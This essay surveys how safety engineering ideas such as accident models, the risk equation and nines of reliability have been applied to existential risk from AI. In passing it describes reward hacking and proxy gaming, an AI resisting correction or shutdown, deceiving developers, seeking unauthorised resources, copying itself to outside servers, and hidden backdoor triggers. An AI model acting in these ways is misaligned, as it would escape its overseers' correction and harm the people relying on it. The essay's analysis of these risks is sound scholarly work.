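# Safety engineering concepts in analyses of existential risk from AI

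## Two traditions: preventing accidents and preventing extinction

Safety engineering is the discipline of preventing accidents in engineered systems such as aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. The study of existential risk covers only events that would drive humanity extinct or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The two fields developed separately, but since about 2020, researchers who see artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of existential risk have been borrowing ideas from safety engineers. The best-known examples are a 2022 paper by the machine learning researchers Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research", and Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024). Safety engineers had by then been arguing for decades over why accidents happen, so the borrowed ideas came from an unsettled field.

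### From broken parts to whole systems

The older view is that accidents happen because something breaks. Moisture corrodes a pressurised steel tank, the wall weakens, the tank bursts, and fragments hit people nearby. An engineer who describes the accident as an event chain can see where to interrupt it, such as by plating the steel, using thicker metal, or fitting a diaphragm that bursts before the tank does. A fault tree starts from the accident instead. The analyst puts the accident at the top and works down through its possible causes, stopping at events whose frequency someone can estimate, such as a stuck valve or a missed alarm. Where two events must both occur, the branches meet at an AND gate. If each of two valves sticks once in a thousand uses, and they stick independently, both stick together once in a million uses. Adding a second valve is therefore an inexpensive way to make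 the system much safer, as long as the failures remain independent.

Event chains and fault trees of this sort are component failure models, which attribute accidents to failed parts or human errors. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson granted that they work well for physical breakdowns in fairly simple machines, but criticized them for what they leave out, using Bhopal as her example. In December 1984, a Union Carbide plant in the Indian city released a cloud of toxic gas that killed about 2,000 people by conservative estimates. An event chain for the disaster starts with a worker washing out some pipes. Nobody had inserted the metal disc that should have backed up the valves, so water leaked into a tank of methyl isocyanate. The tank's contents exploded, a relief valve opened, and the wind carried the gas into the city.

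All of that is true, but the company had already dropped refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut the workforce at Bhopal in a series of cost savings, and a similar leak had occurred the year before. Leveson concluded that if the disc had been in place, something else would have set off the disaster. Her conclusion can't be tested, but the earlier leak is decent evidence for it.

Leveson had a further reason to doubt redundancy, which came from software. A spare pump helps because pumps wear out at different times, but a spare copy of a program contains the same design mistake as the original. Even separately written versions need extra code to manage them. Leveson cites a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its control system. Every software problem in its flight tests was in the extra code, while the simpler control software worked perfectly.

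A systemic accident model starts from the interactions between parts, the organisation around them, and the gradual weakening of whatever was keeping the system within safe limits. According to Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), aerospace engineers such as C. O. Miller and Jerome Lederer founded a school of this kind, called System Safety, in the 1950s to cope with military aircraft and ballistic missiles. Mainstream reliability engineering then displaced many of its ideas, and Leveson presents her own work as a return to them.

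### Reliable and unsafe: the Mars Polar Lander

The dispute is hard to follow without her definitions. For Leveson, an accident is an undesired and unplanned event that ends in a loss, and a loss can be a death but also a wrecked spacecraft or a polluted river. Safety is freedom from accidents. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions; a component that doesn't meet them has failed. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to an accident if the surroundings are bad enough. (Hendrycks and other writers on AI usually mean something broader by "hazard", namely any source of danger. That can take in an outside attacker or a commercial race, which on Leveson's usage are things that might push a system into a hazardous state.)

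Under these definitions, a system can have either safety or reliability without the other. A chemical plant can run without interruption while leaking poison into the neighbourhood, and a machine that keeps breaking down can be safe if it always stops in a harmless position. Sometimes the two conflict. For example, the best protections against accidental detonation of a nuclear bomb also make it less likely to detonate when intended.

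Leveson's main illustration is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost on 3 December 1999. The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board appointed by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, traces the probable cause to how the flight software detected touchdown. Each of the three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The software read the sensors a hundred times a second, and two positive readings in a row switched on a flag meaning "touchdown". The legs unfolded while the lander was still high above the surface, hanging from its parachute. In tests, the jolt usually produced a false pulse long enough for two readings, so the software almost certainly switched on the flag at that point.

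The pulse died away, but the flag stayed on. At 40 metres the radar triggered the part of the program that acts on touchdown. The program first checked for sensors stuck in the "on" position and found none. Then it read the flag and cut the engines. The lander would have been falling at about 13 metres per second at that point and would have hit the ground at about 22, instead of the intended 2.4. The board could not prove any of this because the lander sent no data during the descent. It listed other failures as plausible but had little doubt about the cause.

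The engineers deliberately started reading the sensors early to avoid sudden changes in processor load, which had caused trouble on other missions. A requirement for the whole system prohibited using the readings until the last few metres, but whoever drew up the software specification left it out. A separate inquiry, whose findings SpaceNews published as *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, likewise found no software requirement to clear false signals before using the sensor data. Testers could have caught the mistake in June 1998, when they unfolded the legs with the touchdown code running, but the sensors were miswired. Technicians fixed the wiring and pressed on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but never repeated the unfolding.

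In Leveson's reading, no component failed. Noise from the legs was normal and expected, and the software did what its requirements specified. The spacecraft crashed because its designers had not accounted for how the legs and the engine software would interact.

Whether "no component failed" is right depends on whether the software is judged against the system requirement, which it didn't meet, or the software specification, which it did. JPL's board wrote that the logic meant to ignore early signals was "not properly implemented", which sounds like a component failure. Her practical point holds either way, because a perfectly reliable second copy of that program would have shut the engines down at the same moment.

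Another detail in the report is more awkward for her argument. After JPL lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, more than fifty of its senior experts used a fault tree to assess the lander's descent. The tree included premature triggering of the touchdown sensor, but the contractor, Lockheed Martin, described the software's design and testing in a way that left the team with no concerns. The older method had found the right event, but it couldn't supply an accurate account of how the code behaved. That knowledge was scattered among people who were building a lander for about half the cost of its predecessor, many of them working 60-hour weeks. The board blamed those conditions for a breakdown in communication between groups, which has no obvious place in a fault tree.

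### Theories of the systemic accident

Four bodies of work come up again and again when writers on AI cite this tradition.

The sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, prompted by the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In what is known as normal accident theory, he argued that some serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, however hard people try to prevent them. A system is complex if operators cannot follow how its parts interact, and tightly coupled if one event affects the next with no slack between them.

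Other researchers studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that nonetheless run for long periods without disaster. They attribute the record of these high reliability organisations to constant training, redundancy, a culture of noticing small anomalies, and a habit of letting people on the spot make decisions within shared goals. Leveson argues that reliability does not imply safety in organisations, just as she does for valves.

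Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, described the control of dangerous work as a stack of levels, from government through regulators, companies and managers down to the staff who do the job. People at every level adjust how they work under pressure to save money and effort, and the whole system drifts towards the edge of what is safe, until some ordinary variation causes an accident. He used this model to analyse the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off Zeebrugge in 1987, which killed 193 people. The ferry had sailed with its bow doors open, but decisions about ship design, berths and timetables also contributed to the disaster, and the people who made them could not see one another's choices.

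Leveson's own theory, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. Each level of a system has to enforce safety constraints on the level below, using a model of what is happening there. Accidents happen when the control is inadequate or the model is wrong. The lander's "touchdown" flag was a wrong model of this kind. Leveson also based a hazard analysis method, STPA, on the theory.

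### Extinction and the goals of one agent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper. It overlaps with the broader term "global catastrophic risk", which also covers events that would kill a large part of humanity but leave survivors. In *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), Avin, Wintle and colleagues surveyed that literature and found that researchers had mainly traced a causal path from a catastrophic event to worldwide loss of life. Such a path closely resembles what Leveson calls an event chain.

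In the case of AI, the first event in the chain was usually the arrival of a machine far more capable than people and with the wrong goals. Preventing this is the problem of alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Bridges and reactors don't raise this problem because they have no goals, but a program that learns by maximising a score has something like a goal, and the score is only a stand-in for what its designers want. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (ML is machine learning), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) give the example of a program that learned to play a boat racing game. It got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats, and it never finished the race. They expect the same problem with any learned measure of human values, because a system that maximises the measure has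 an incentive to find its errors.

The step from there to a single agent comes mostly from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Whatever its goal, a very capable system can generally achieve more of it by staying switched on and gathering resources, so it has a reason to resist correction. If it can also out-plan every company, army and regulator, the quality of those institutions stops mattering once the system is running, and only its goals are left to study. Given these premises, this is a good reason to leave the organisation out of the analysis. The reason is weaker if capability is spread across many systems and firms, or if the developer's habits determine whether anyone notices the wrong goal before release. Bostrom had worked on part of this problem in a 2013 model with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, which examined how a race to build AI gives competitors an incentive to skimp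 on safety.

Work on less exotic systems kept much the same focus. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Dario Amodei and colleagues published in 2016, uses the term "accidents" and draws its examples from an imaginary cleaning robot. Its five problems include harmful side effects and "reward hacking", in which the robot earns its score without doing the job. All five concern a single learner, its objective and its training. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) places that paper mostly under alignment and robustness, and credits Hendrycks and colleagues with the wider scope that includes monitoring and systemic effects.

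### First contacts, 2014 to 2021

Accident theory reached AI through work on weapons. Scott Sagan applied Perrow's ideas to American nuclear forces in 1993, and John Borrie (2014) and Paul Scharre (2016) analysed autonomous weapons in similar terms. In *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2018) extended the argument to AI in general. He argued that AI systems meet both of Perrow's criteria, since machine learning systems are opaque and many of them act faster than a human supervisor can intervene. He added that other industries learn from near misses, but it may be unclear what a near miss would look like in an opaque system. He also pointed out that the monitors and tripwires engineers add for safety are extra parts that can fail unnoticed or interact with the rest of the system.

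Maas allowed for exceptions, such as a biased sentencing algorithm, which does real harm but acts through courts that have time to notice it. He was concerned with narrow AI in markets, infrastructure and war, not extinction. He argued by analogy, showing that AI systems have the features Perrow worried about, but he did not measure how often they have accidents. He described his own proposals for prevention as "largely speculative".

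Avin and colleagues, at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, approached the subject from the opposite side in the same year. They proposed classifying catastrophes by the critical system that breaks down, the mechanism that spreads the damage worldwide, and the failure of prevention or mitigation that lets it happen. The last category includes biased individuals, badly designed institutions and weak international bodies. Their example was the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, before which the same Japanese authorities had both supervised and promoted the nuclear industry. Their view of catastrophe is systemic, but it connects only loosely to safety engineering, because they modelled their treatment of human factors on the Sendai Framework, an international agreement on disaster risk written mainly for natural hazards. AI is one of the eight scenarios in their table, where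 it appears as a weapon.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021), by two computer scientists at the University of Louisville, was the first deliberate attempt to put the two traditions side by side. It combined normal accident theory and high reliability theory with Amodei and colleagues' list of problems. It also adopted an earlier suggestion by Shrivastava and colleagues that the two accident theories describe different periods in an organisation's life. An organisation is highly reliable while good habits hold, but practice then drifts away from procedure, and people are unprepared when they suddenly need to coordinate closely. This suggestion somewhat weakens Maas's argument, which relies on accidents being "inevitable", because an accident that is bound to happen eventually may take far longer to occur than the system stays in use.

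Williams and Yampolskiy also reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures and found some degree of malicious intent in only 8. They noted that a learner that cheats its way to an impossible score is doing what its designers specified. Here the two traditions overlap, since the lander's software and the racing boat both satisfied the letter of their instructions. Otherwise, the paper presents the traditions side by side without connecting them. Williams and Yampolskiy describe AI safety as a field about the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level ability, and use it to add more risk factors to those from accident theory.

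A few months later, in September 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues approached the subject from within machine learning, setting out four research problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Much of their argument for working on these problems came from safety engineering. They cited a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the most critical safety decisions are made early in a system's development, so people who start work on safety late inherit unsafe designs. They blamed competitive pressure for the shortcuts in Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people. They also suggested that high reliability organisations might one day operate powerful machine learning systems.

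The research that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed fit the older discipline only loosely in places. Under "systemic safety", they proposed using machine learning to strengthen cybersecurity and to help institutions make better decisions. Both concern the surroundings of an AI system, which also matter to Leveson, but neither analyzes who controls what and on what information. Hendrycks and colleagues also pointed out that techniques for electromechanical hardware had not carried over to software, and they expected software techniques not to carry over to machine learning. Leveson had spent twenty years watching engineers struggle to apply old techniques to new software, and she responded by developing a new method of analysis.

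That leaves open what AI researchers were borrowing. Anyone who adopts Leveson's definitions has to name the losses, find the system states that lead to them, and work out which controls are supposed to keep the system out of those states. But researchers can also use "hazard", "safety culture" and "defence in depth" just as good names for worries they already had. Hendrycks and Mazeika applied this vocabulary to human extinction in 2022, which raises the question of whether the analysis of the risk changed or only the words for it.

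## The view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, argued that writers on existential risk from AI lacked a grounded way to discuss risk and mostly relied on "inchoate" hazard analysis. A researcher could describe a frightening scenario and propose a remedy, but had no standard way to explain which part of the danger the remedy reduced, or what else might reduce it. Safety engineers have used such methods in dozens of industries, so Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed starting with those methods.

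Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, treats AI safety as a special case of safety engineering, in which the accidents to avoid are AI-related catastrophes. The argument is that safety engineers study how to avoid accidents in systems of every kind, and an AI model and the company that runs it together form a system. AI's novelty doesn't exempt it, since every technology was once new to safety engineers. Anyone who thinks the discipline doesn't apply to AI therefore has to identify the feature of AI that makes safety engineering's general principles fail.

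He does not recommend copying the safety rules of other industries. His chapter on the subject opens with a warning that each technology has its own uses and dangers, so a protocol from aviation or nuclear weapons could mislead AI developers or leave gaps where the technologies differ. The 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues gives good reasons for this warning. An engineer can inspect an ordinary program, such as aircraft software, line by line, but a machine learning model's behaviour comes from numerical weights that nobody can read in that way. The model also doesn't divide into modules that someone could check separately, and a short patch won't remove its errors.

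The claim is that the concepts of safety engineering apply to AI even where the techniques don't. This is plausible, but the concepts apply easily, since almost anything dangerous has hazards and people exposed to them. They are worth borrowing only if they help researchers find something they would otherwise have missed.

### The risk equation

Hendrycks and Mazeika's main analytical tool is a formula:

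Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" here means how severe and how common the source of danger is. Exposure is how much people, property or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily that contact damages them. The owner of a chemical plant that might leak can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from towns, or vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. An extended version divides the product of the three by "ability to cope", the capacity to recover afterwards.

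Hendrycks's textbook takes the classic risk formula, probability times severity, and splits each factor in two. His example is a wet floor. The chance of an accident depends on how many people cross the floor (exposure) and how slippery it is (probability). The harm depends on how hard the floor is (severity) and how easily the walkers' bones break (vulnerability). If 1,000 people cross in a day and one in 500 slips, two people fall, and halving the number of walkers prevents as many falls as halving each person's chance of slipping. The analyst repeats the calculation for each hazardous event and adds up the results.

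Even without numbers, analysts can use the formula to avoid the common mistake of inferring high risk from a demonstrated capability alone. For example, the risk that an AI system will seize control of a power grid depends on how likely the system is to try, as well as on whether it could.

Hendrycks and Mazeika then match the four research areas from the 2021 paper to the terms of the equation:

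| Research area | An example of the work | Term it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Teaching a self-driving car to ignore a stop sign that a traffic officer is holding upside down | Vulnerability |
| Monitoring | Finding a hidden trigger in a face-recognition system, such as a piece of jewellery that gets any wearer through the door | Exposure |
| Alignment | Making a system honest, or averse to gaining power | Hazard |
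| Systemic safety | Using machine learning to detect intruders on computer networks | All three |

The four research areas match the risk equation only loosely. In the wet floor example, the vulnerable party is the person who might get hurt. Robustness research instead makes the AI model less vulnerable, and the model is also the source of the danger. A model that resists every attack while pursuing a bad goal leaves people as vulnerable as before. Hendrycks and Mazeika's definitions allow this use, since they count systems among the things a hazard can affect, but "vulnerability" then refers to a person in one case and a model in the other. Monitoring also fits imperfectly, because it reduces exposure only if somebody acts on the warning. The four areas date from 2021 and were matched to the equation in 2022, so the equation organised an existing research agenda.

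Hendrycks and Mazeika also sort risks by scope into three levels, drawing partly on a 2001 Pentagon review of defence strategy. AI system risks concern whether an individual system can operate safely. Operational risks concern the organisation running the system, and include stolen models and a weak safety culture. Institutional and societal risks, such as an arms race, concern the wider world that shapes AI. These levels change the analysis more than the equation does, because the older literature on a single misaligned agent deals almost entirely with the first. An anomaly detector might work well in the laboratory and still fail at the operational level if it raises so many false alarms that staff stop reading them.

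### Proxy gaming as a test case

Proxy gaming is the textbook's term for scoring well while missing the real goal, as the racing boat did. A company might train a video service to maximise viewing time as a proxy for how much people value what they watch. The service may learn to show conspiracy theories, because they keep some viewers watching for hours.

Hendrycks applies each term to this kind of hazard. Engineers can reduce exposure by watching for odd behaviour to catch the gaming early. They can reduce the hazard by aiming the system at something closer to the real goal, and by limiting its power so that a mistake does less damage. They can reduce vulnerability by making the stand-in more accurate and harder to manipulate, or by making people less dependent on the system.

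The 2022 paper gives more detail on the idea of a stand-in that is hard to manipulate. Hendrycks and Mazeika imagine one AI model that has learned a measure of human values and uses it to score another model's actions. The second model looks for actions that score highly, and some of those will score highly only because the measure is wrong. If researchers make such errors hard enough to find, the second model's easiest way to score highly may be to do what people wanted.

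The equation is useful here because it covers limits on power and people's dependence on the system, which somebody thinking only about how to write a better objective could easily overlook. But it doesn't separate the remedies cleanly. Hendrycks puts a more ideal goal under hazard and a more accurate proxy under vulnerability, though these are nearly the same remedy. The equation also can't show which remedy would help most, because nobody has numbers to put into it.

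### Nines of reliability

For the probability of failure, Hendrycks and Mazeika do offer a scale. They took it from the mathematician Terence Tao, who proposed "nines of safety" as a unit of risk in 2021. If p is the probability of success, the number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, one that succeeds 99% of the time has two, and one that succeeds 99.99% of the time has four. Each extra nine cuts the number of failures to a tenth. According to an exercise on the textbook's website, *Nines of Reliability*, improving from 62% to 63% adds only 0.012 nines. Improving from 98% to 99% adds about 0.3, because it halves the failures. The scale doesn't measure how severe failures are, so a game-playing program and a self-driving car can both have three nines.

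A number of nines is also hard to interpret without the period or number of uses it covers. If failures are independent, a system with four nines for each decision has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 10,000 decisions, which gives it only 0.2 nines over the whole run. Großmann (2026) likewise argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that, for AI in general, even rare failures can add up to a substantial risk at a large enough scale.

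Hendrycks and Mazeika's most striking claim is that one more nine of reliability against existential catastrophe would make civilisation last ten times longer on average. The arithmetic is roughly right. With a 10% risk in every century, the catastrophe comes on average in the tenth century, after about 1,000 years. With a 1% risk it comes in the hundredth, after about 10,000. (They assume a Poisson process, in which the catastrophe can strike at any moment at a constant rate. That gives about 950 and 9,950 years.)

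The result depends heavily on the assumption, which they call simplistic, that the risk stays the same in every century. If the risk falls to 1% for one century and then returns to 10%, the average lifetime rises from 1,000 years to only 1,090. If all the danger falls in the century when people first build very powerful AI, the extra nine raises the chance of survival from 90% to 99%, which is a large benefit but makes the expected future only 1.1 times as long. Other dangers also reduce the effect. If nuclear war and pandemics together add a constant 1% per century, cutting the risk from AI from 10% to 1% makes civilisation last about five and a half times longer.

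The assumption also supports their claim that adding nines "does not suffer steeply diminishing returns". Under constant risk, the second nine adds 9,000 years and the third adds 90,000. But if only one century is dangerous, the second nine adds nine percentage points to the chance of survival and the third adds 0.9, so the returns diminish steeply. The third nine might still be worth the effort, given what is at stake, but the reason would be the value of the future, not the tenfold formula.

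### Dividing by zero

The equation's "ability to cope" term is a problem for existential risks. By definition, nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe, so the term is zero. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that the equation shows such a risk to be "limitlessly great".

The equation divides by the ability to cope, so risk is undefined when that ability is zero. As the ability approaches zero, the risk grows without limit for any hazard that poses some danger. An asteroid strike with a one-in-a-million chance and an AI takeover with a one-in-ten chance both end up with infinite risk, so the equation can no longer be used to rank them. Reducing either probability tenfold still leaves the risk infinite. An extra nine of reliability would therefore be worthless, which contradicts Hendrycks and Mazeika's own argument for adding nines.

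They reply that the equation is "notional" and that its multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". Hendrycks similarly disclaims mathematical rigour for the textbook's version, which he means only to convey that increasing any factor increases the risk. This is a good defence of the equation as a checklist, but a checklist can't establish that a risk is infinite, because that conclusion requires actual division. The simplest fix is to drop the coping term for existential catastrophes, since their severity already accounts for their permanence, and compare them by probability.

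Coping still matters before the loss becomes permanent. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes loss of control as the extreme end of a range of behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, deceiving developers and seeking unauthorised resources. These behaviours become a loss of control when they happen on a large enough scale and neither humans nor better-behaved AIs manage to correct them. People may well recover if an AI copies itself to an outside server, so the full equation makes sense for events like that.

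### Reducing risk or solving alignment

Hendrycks dislikes the phrase "solving the alignment problem". He takes it to mean matching AI to human values perfectly, which in theory would remove the risk altogether. He points out that AI developers talk about improving capabilities, not "solving the intelligence problem", and he wants safety researchers to talk about making AI safer. He worries that people looking for a perfect solution will neglect measures that would help a good deal. In the 2022 paper, for example, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend removing weaknesses from AI systems so that attacks on them take more resources. This deters some attackers and weakens others, though it never makes an attack impossible.

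Some people treat alignment as a problem to solve once. Großmann cites the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long worked on alignment, which argued in 2026 for stopping AI development until someone solves it. Großmann, like Hendrycks, treats safety as permanent work, partly for mathematical reasons. Verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so every known method can take an impractical amount of time in the worst case. For sufficiently general architectures, no procedure can decide in every case whether a system is aligned. Großmann accepts that these are worst-case results and that narrow alignment problems may be solvable. The results rule out a universal test for alignment, but they don't show that any particular system will misbehave.

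Carlsmith's definition of "solving" the problem avoids most of this criticism. He would call the problem solved once people had built superintelligent agents (AIs vastly better than human experts at almost every cognitive task) and could safely get the main benefits of their abilities without having lost control. The agents' motives need not be perfect, and the safety need not last for ever. He thinks insisting on permanence would be an attempt to control the future too tightly. His definition even allows for people losing control soon afterwards, for instance because another developer's AI has already escaped.

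Hendrycks's criticism therefore applies to a stronger idea of "solving" than Carlsmith's. But they still disagree about the goal, since Carlsmith wants to reach a particular point, after which safe superintelligent AIs could help with any remaining danger, while Hendrycks wants to keep reducing the risk. The choice matters most if partial success is worth little. If an almost-aligned superintelligence is as deadly as an unaligned one, the risk barely falls until researchers are close to a solution, and it would be a mistake to credit them for each small improvement.

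Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects effort to reduce the risk more steadily. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he describes the risk as "very elastic to how much people try". He thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. These are one researcher's estimates, but they are consistent with the risk-reduction view.

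Hendrycks suggests a target of less than a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe per century, or four nines. At a constant rate, that is about one in a million per year, though nobody could confirm such a figure by observation. Current estimates are far higher. The same Transformer article reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. If the new estimate covers roughly a century, it is still 500 to 800 times the target.

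The target may even be lenient by engineering standards. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in the same article that companies must make AI "millions of times safer" to match the level of risk people accept from nuclear reactors. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online comparison of safety standards, finds that most fields require very high probabilities of safety even though much less is at stake.

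### Work that isn't engineering

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, object to defining the field as a branch of engineering. They argue that AI safety should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. If calling the field safety engineering meant only that, the word "engineering" would add nothing. To add something, the definition must mean that safety engineering has distinctive methods and that research counts as AI safety only to the extent that it applies them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this view the Engineering Conception.

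They then list work that it would exclude, including Bostrom's theoretical argument that agents with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources, attempts to estimate the probability of catastrophe, philosophical work on what AI should be aligned with, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used in training. All of this work aims to prevent harm, but in their view none of it is recognisably engineering.

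To show why this matters, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three ways of organising AI safety research. One community chooses projects and expert advisers purely by how much harm they can be expected to prevent. Another considers only catastrophic harm from future systems. A community built on the Engineering Conception tries to prevent harm of any kind but insists on engineering methods, so it passes over some good projects and ignores some people worth consulting. AI companies could also claim to be committed to safety while neglecting research outside engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are particularly concerned about autonomous AI agents, which they think have no analogue in traditional safety engineering.

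The comparison is slightly too simple, because a shared set of methods might make a community better at judging which projects will prevent harm. That judgement is very difficult for catastrophes that have never happened, and improving it might outweigh the disadvantage of an extra restriction on the choice of projects. The restriction can't improve the choice if all the communities judge equally well.

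It is also unclear how much of this applies to Hendrycks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's example of the strong view is a 2023 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. Their discussion of safety engineering cites Hendrycks only in a footnote listing people who connect that field with AI safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika take many of their hazards, such as deception and power-seeking, from the literature that the Engineering Conception would exclude. Their list of research problems includes building AI that can do moral philosophy, and they count regulation among the factors that affect safety. Licensing is also a poor example of something outside engineering, since Rasmussen's model of accidents already included governments and regulators.

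This breadth raises the original dilemma again. If moral philosophy counts as safety engineering, the label no longer excludes much and is no more informative than "research that prevents harm". Hendrycks does restrict the subject by defining AI safety as the avoidance of catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject that restriction too, because the same research often helps prevent both catastrophes and lesser harms. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from.

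*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) shows that it is possible to accept one of the two restrictions without the other. It recommends grounding AI safety in traditional safety engineering without making existential risk the main focus. Nothing in safety engineering gives extinction priority over, say, faulty medical software. Hendrycks's reasons for focusing on extinction come largely from theoretical arguments about very capable agents, which are among the first things a strict engineering definition would exclude.

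## The argument that safety research works through diffuse factors

People who treat AI safety as the gradual reduction of risk still need to know which research reduces it. In 2022 a common test was to ask what short chain of events would lead from a successful project to safer advanced AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought it simplistic to demand this of every project. Their argument has four steps:

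1. Accidents in complex systems have many causes, and some of the most important are indirect.
2. Demanding a direct link between research and a particular failure assumes that causes follow one another in a straight line, so it excludes the indirect ones.
3. Research can change indirect causes, such as the cost of a safety feature.
4. Research can therefore reduce existential risk without fixing any particular failure.

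Hendrycks and Mazeika call these indirect causes "diffuse contributing factors". A diffuse factor changes the chance of many accidents without directly causing any one of them.

### Spilled drinks

Hendrycks's textbook explains the idea with the example of a crowded event where guests keep spilling their drinks. They do so largely because the room is so full that they bump into each other, so the planner would do better to book a bigger venue or invite fewer people than to ask those who spilled drinks last time to be more careful.

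Suppose there are 200 guests, and each of the 19,900 possible pairs is equally likely to collide. If ten guests become so careful that they never collide with anyone, the number of possible collisions falls by only about a tenth. If the planner instead invites 100 people, it falls by three quarters, to 4,950, without anyone having to take more care.

The textbook applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. A single armed AI system wouldn't necessarily start a war, but having such systems at all makes a disaster more likely. Minimising their use might therefore work better than adding safeguards to each one.

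Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, who worked for him, gave more examples in Pragmatic AI Safety, a 2022 series of forum posts. Not all smokers get lung cancer, and a smoker who gets it might have got it anyway, but quitting is clearly a good way to avoid the disease. Likewise, it is usually impossible to attribute a particular child's survival to economic growth, yet child mortality falls as countries get richer.

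The claim that indirect causes matter is the best supported part of the argument. Cost-cutting at Bhopal is one example. *Safety III* (2026), a paper on applying systems thinking to healthcare, traces many of aviation's most effective safety improvements to social and organisational changes. In a talk at the Technical AI Safety Conference 2026, a former risk modeller at the British government's AI Security Institute extended the claim to human extinction. The speaker argued that even if one reckless or malicious act sets off the disaster, failures of process will have built up beforehand. This is an extrapolation, since there are no past human extinctions to study.

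### Direct links and long ones

Hendrycks and Mazeika object to explaining failures through direct links because complex systems contain feedback loops, circular causes and effects that come from many parts interacting. An analyst who works backwards from a failure to its "root cause" will miss these, so Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer to ask how various factors contributed.

A demand for a direct link does exclude indirect causes by definition, but a sceptical funder can ask for a link without insisting that it be direct or simple. The event planner can easily explain how a smaller guest list prevents spills. Woodside and Hendrycks accept that researchers still need to understand how their work leads to safety, however roundabout the route. They add that a good explanation may depend on expertise and be hard to give a newcomer in a few minutes. That is plausible, but it also makes it harder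 for outsiders to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum disputed the theory behind this argument. Woodside and Hendrycks had written that "reductionism is not enough", because analysing the parts of a system separately distorts how the whole behaves. The commenter replied that this is true only if the analyst then combines the parts linearly. Epidemiologists divide an epidemic into parts and still model its feedback by running the calculation repeatedly and accepting statistical answers. The commenter also complained that the post broke the AI safety community down into flow charts and bulleted lists of considerations, though this was probably the best anyone could do.

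The complaint also applies to the 2022 paper. Hendrycks and Mazeika say the factors interact, but they only list them and don't model how a change in one affects the others.

### How the factors are supposed to act

A safety feature can require money, computing power or time, or make the product perform worse. The textbook gives the example of transparency, which might require a developer to restrict a model to actions that it can clearly explain, and this could make the model less useful. Companies are less likely to include a feature when these drawbacks are larger, so research that reduces them should lead more companies to adopt the feature.

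Safety teams also need resources. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask whether a company has a safety team, how many people are on it, and how much computing power and money for data it gets. A team that lacks the resources for the necessary experiments may never discover that a model is dangerous. Incentives affect who works on safety, because researchers have little reason to choose it if their field rewards only work on more capable AI.

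Competition works against all of this. Companies in a hurry cut corners and ignore warning signs, and if a less careful rival is moving faster, the others may lower their standards to keep up. Another forum commenter asked who would enforce a safety culture under these conditions, since a company that adopts one loses ground to competitors that spend more on capabilities. Cheaper safety features partly address this problem because careful companies give up less by adopting them.

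Leaders matter because they decide how to respond to warnings, and imprudent ones may continue despite them. Regulation can make companies train staff and maintain equipment, and public concern brings scrutiny, though Hendrycks and Mazeika note that both often come only after something has gone wrong.

Research has much more influence over some of these factors than others. A technical paper can make a safety feature cheaper but can't do much about a commercial race or a reckless chief executive. Hendrycks and Mazeika do propose AI systems that would forecast political events and point out inconsistencies in a leader's thinking, but they call this proposal tentative because the same research might make AI more capable in general.

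For choosing between factors, the textbook offers a list of twelve "leverage points" by the environmental scientist Donella Meadows. These are places in a system where a small change can make a large difference, listed roughly from least to most powerful. The list starts with numbers such as taxes and budgets, then the size of reserves and the physical layout. Next come delays and feedback loops, followed by who receives what information, what the rules are, and how well the system can reorganise itself. The list ends with the system's goal, the outlook that produced the goal, and the recognition that other outlooks exist.

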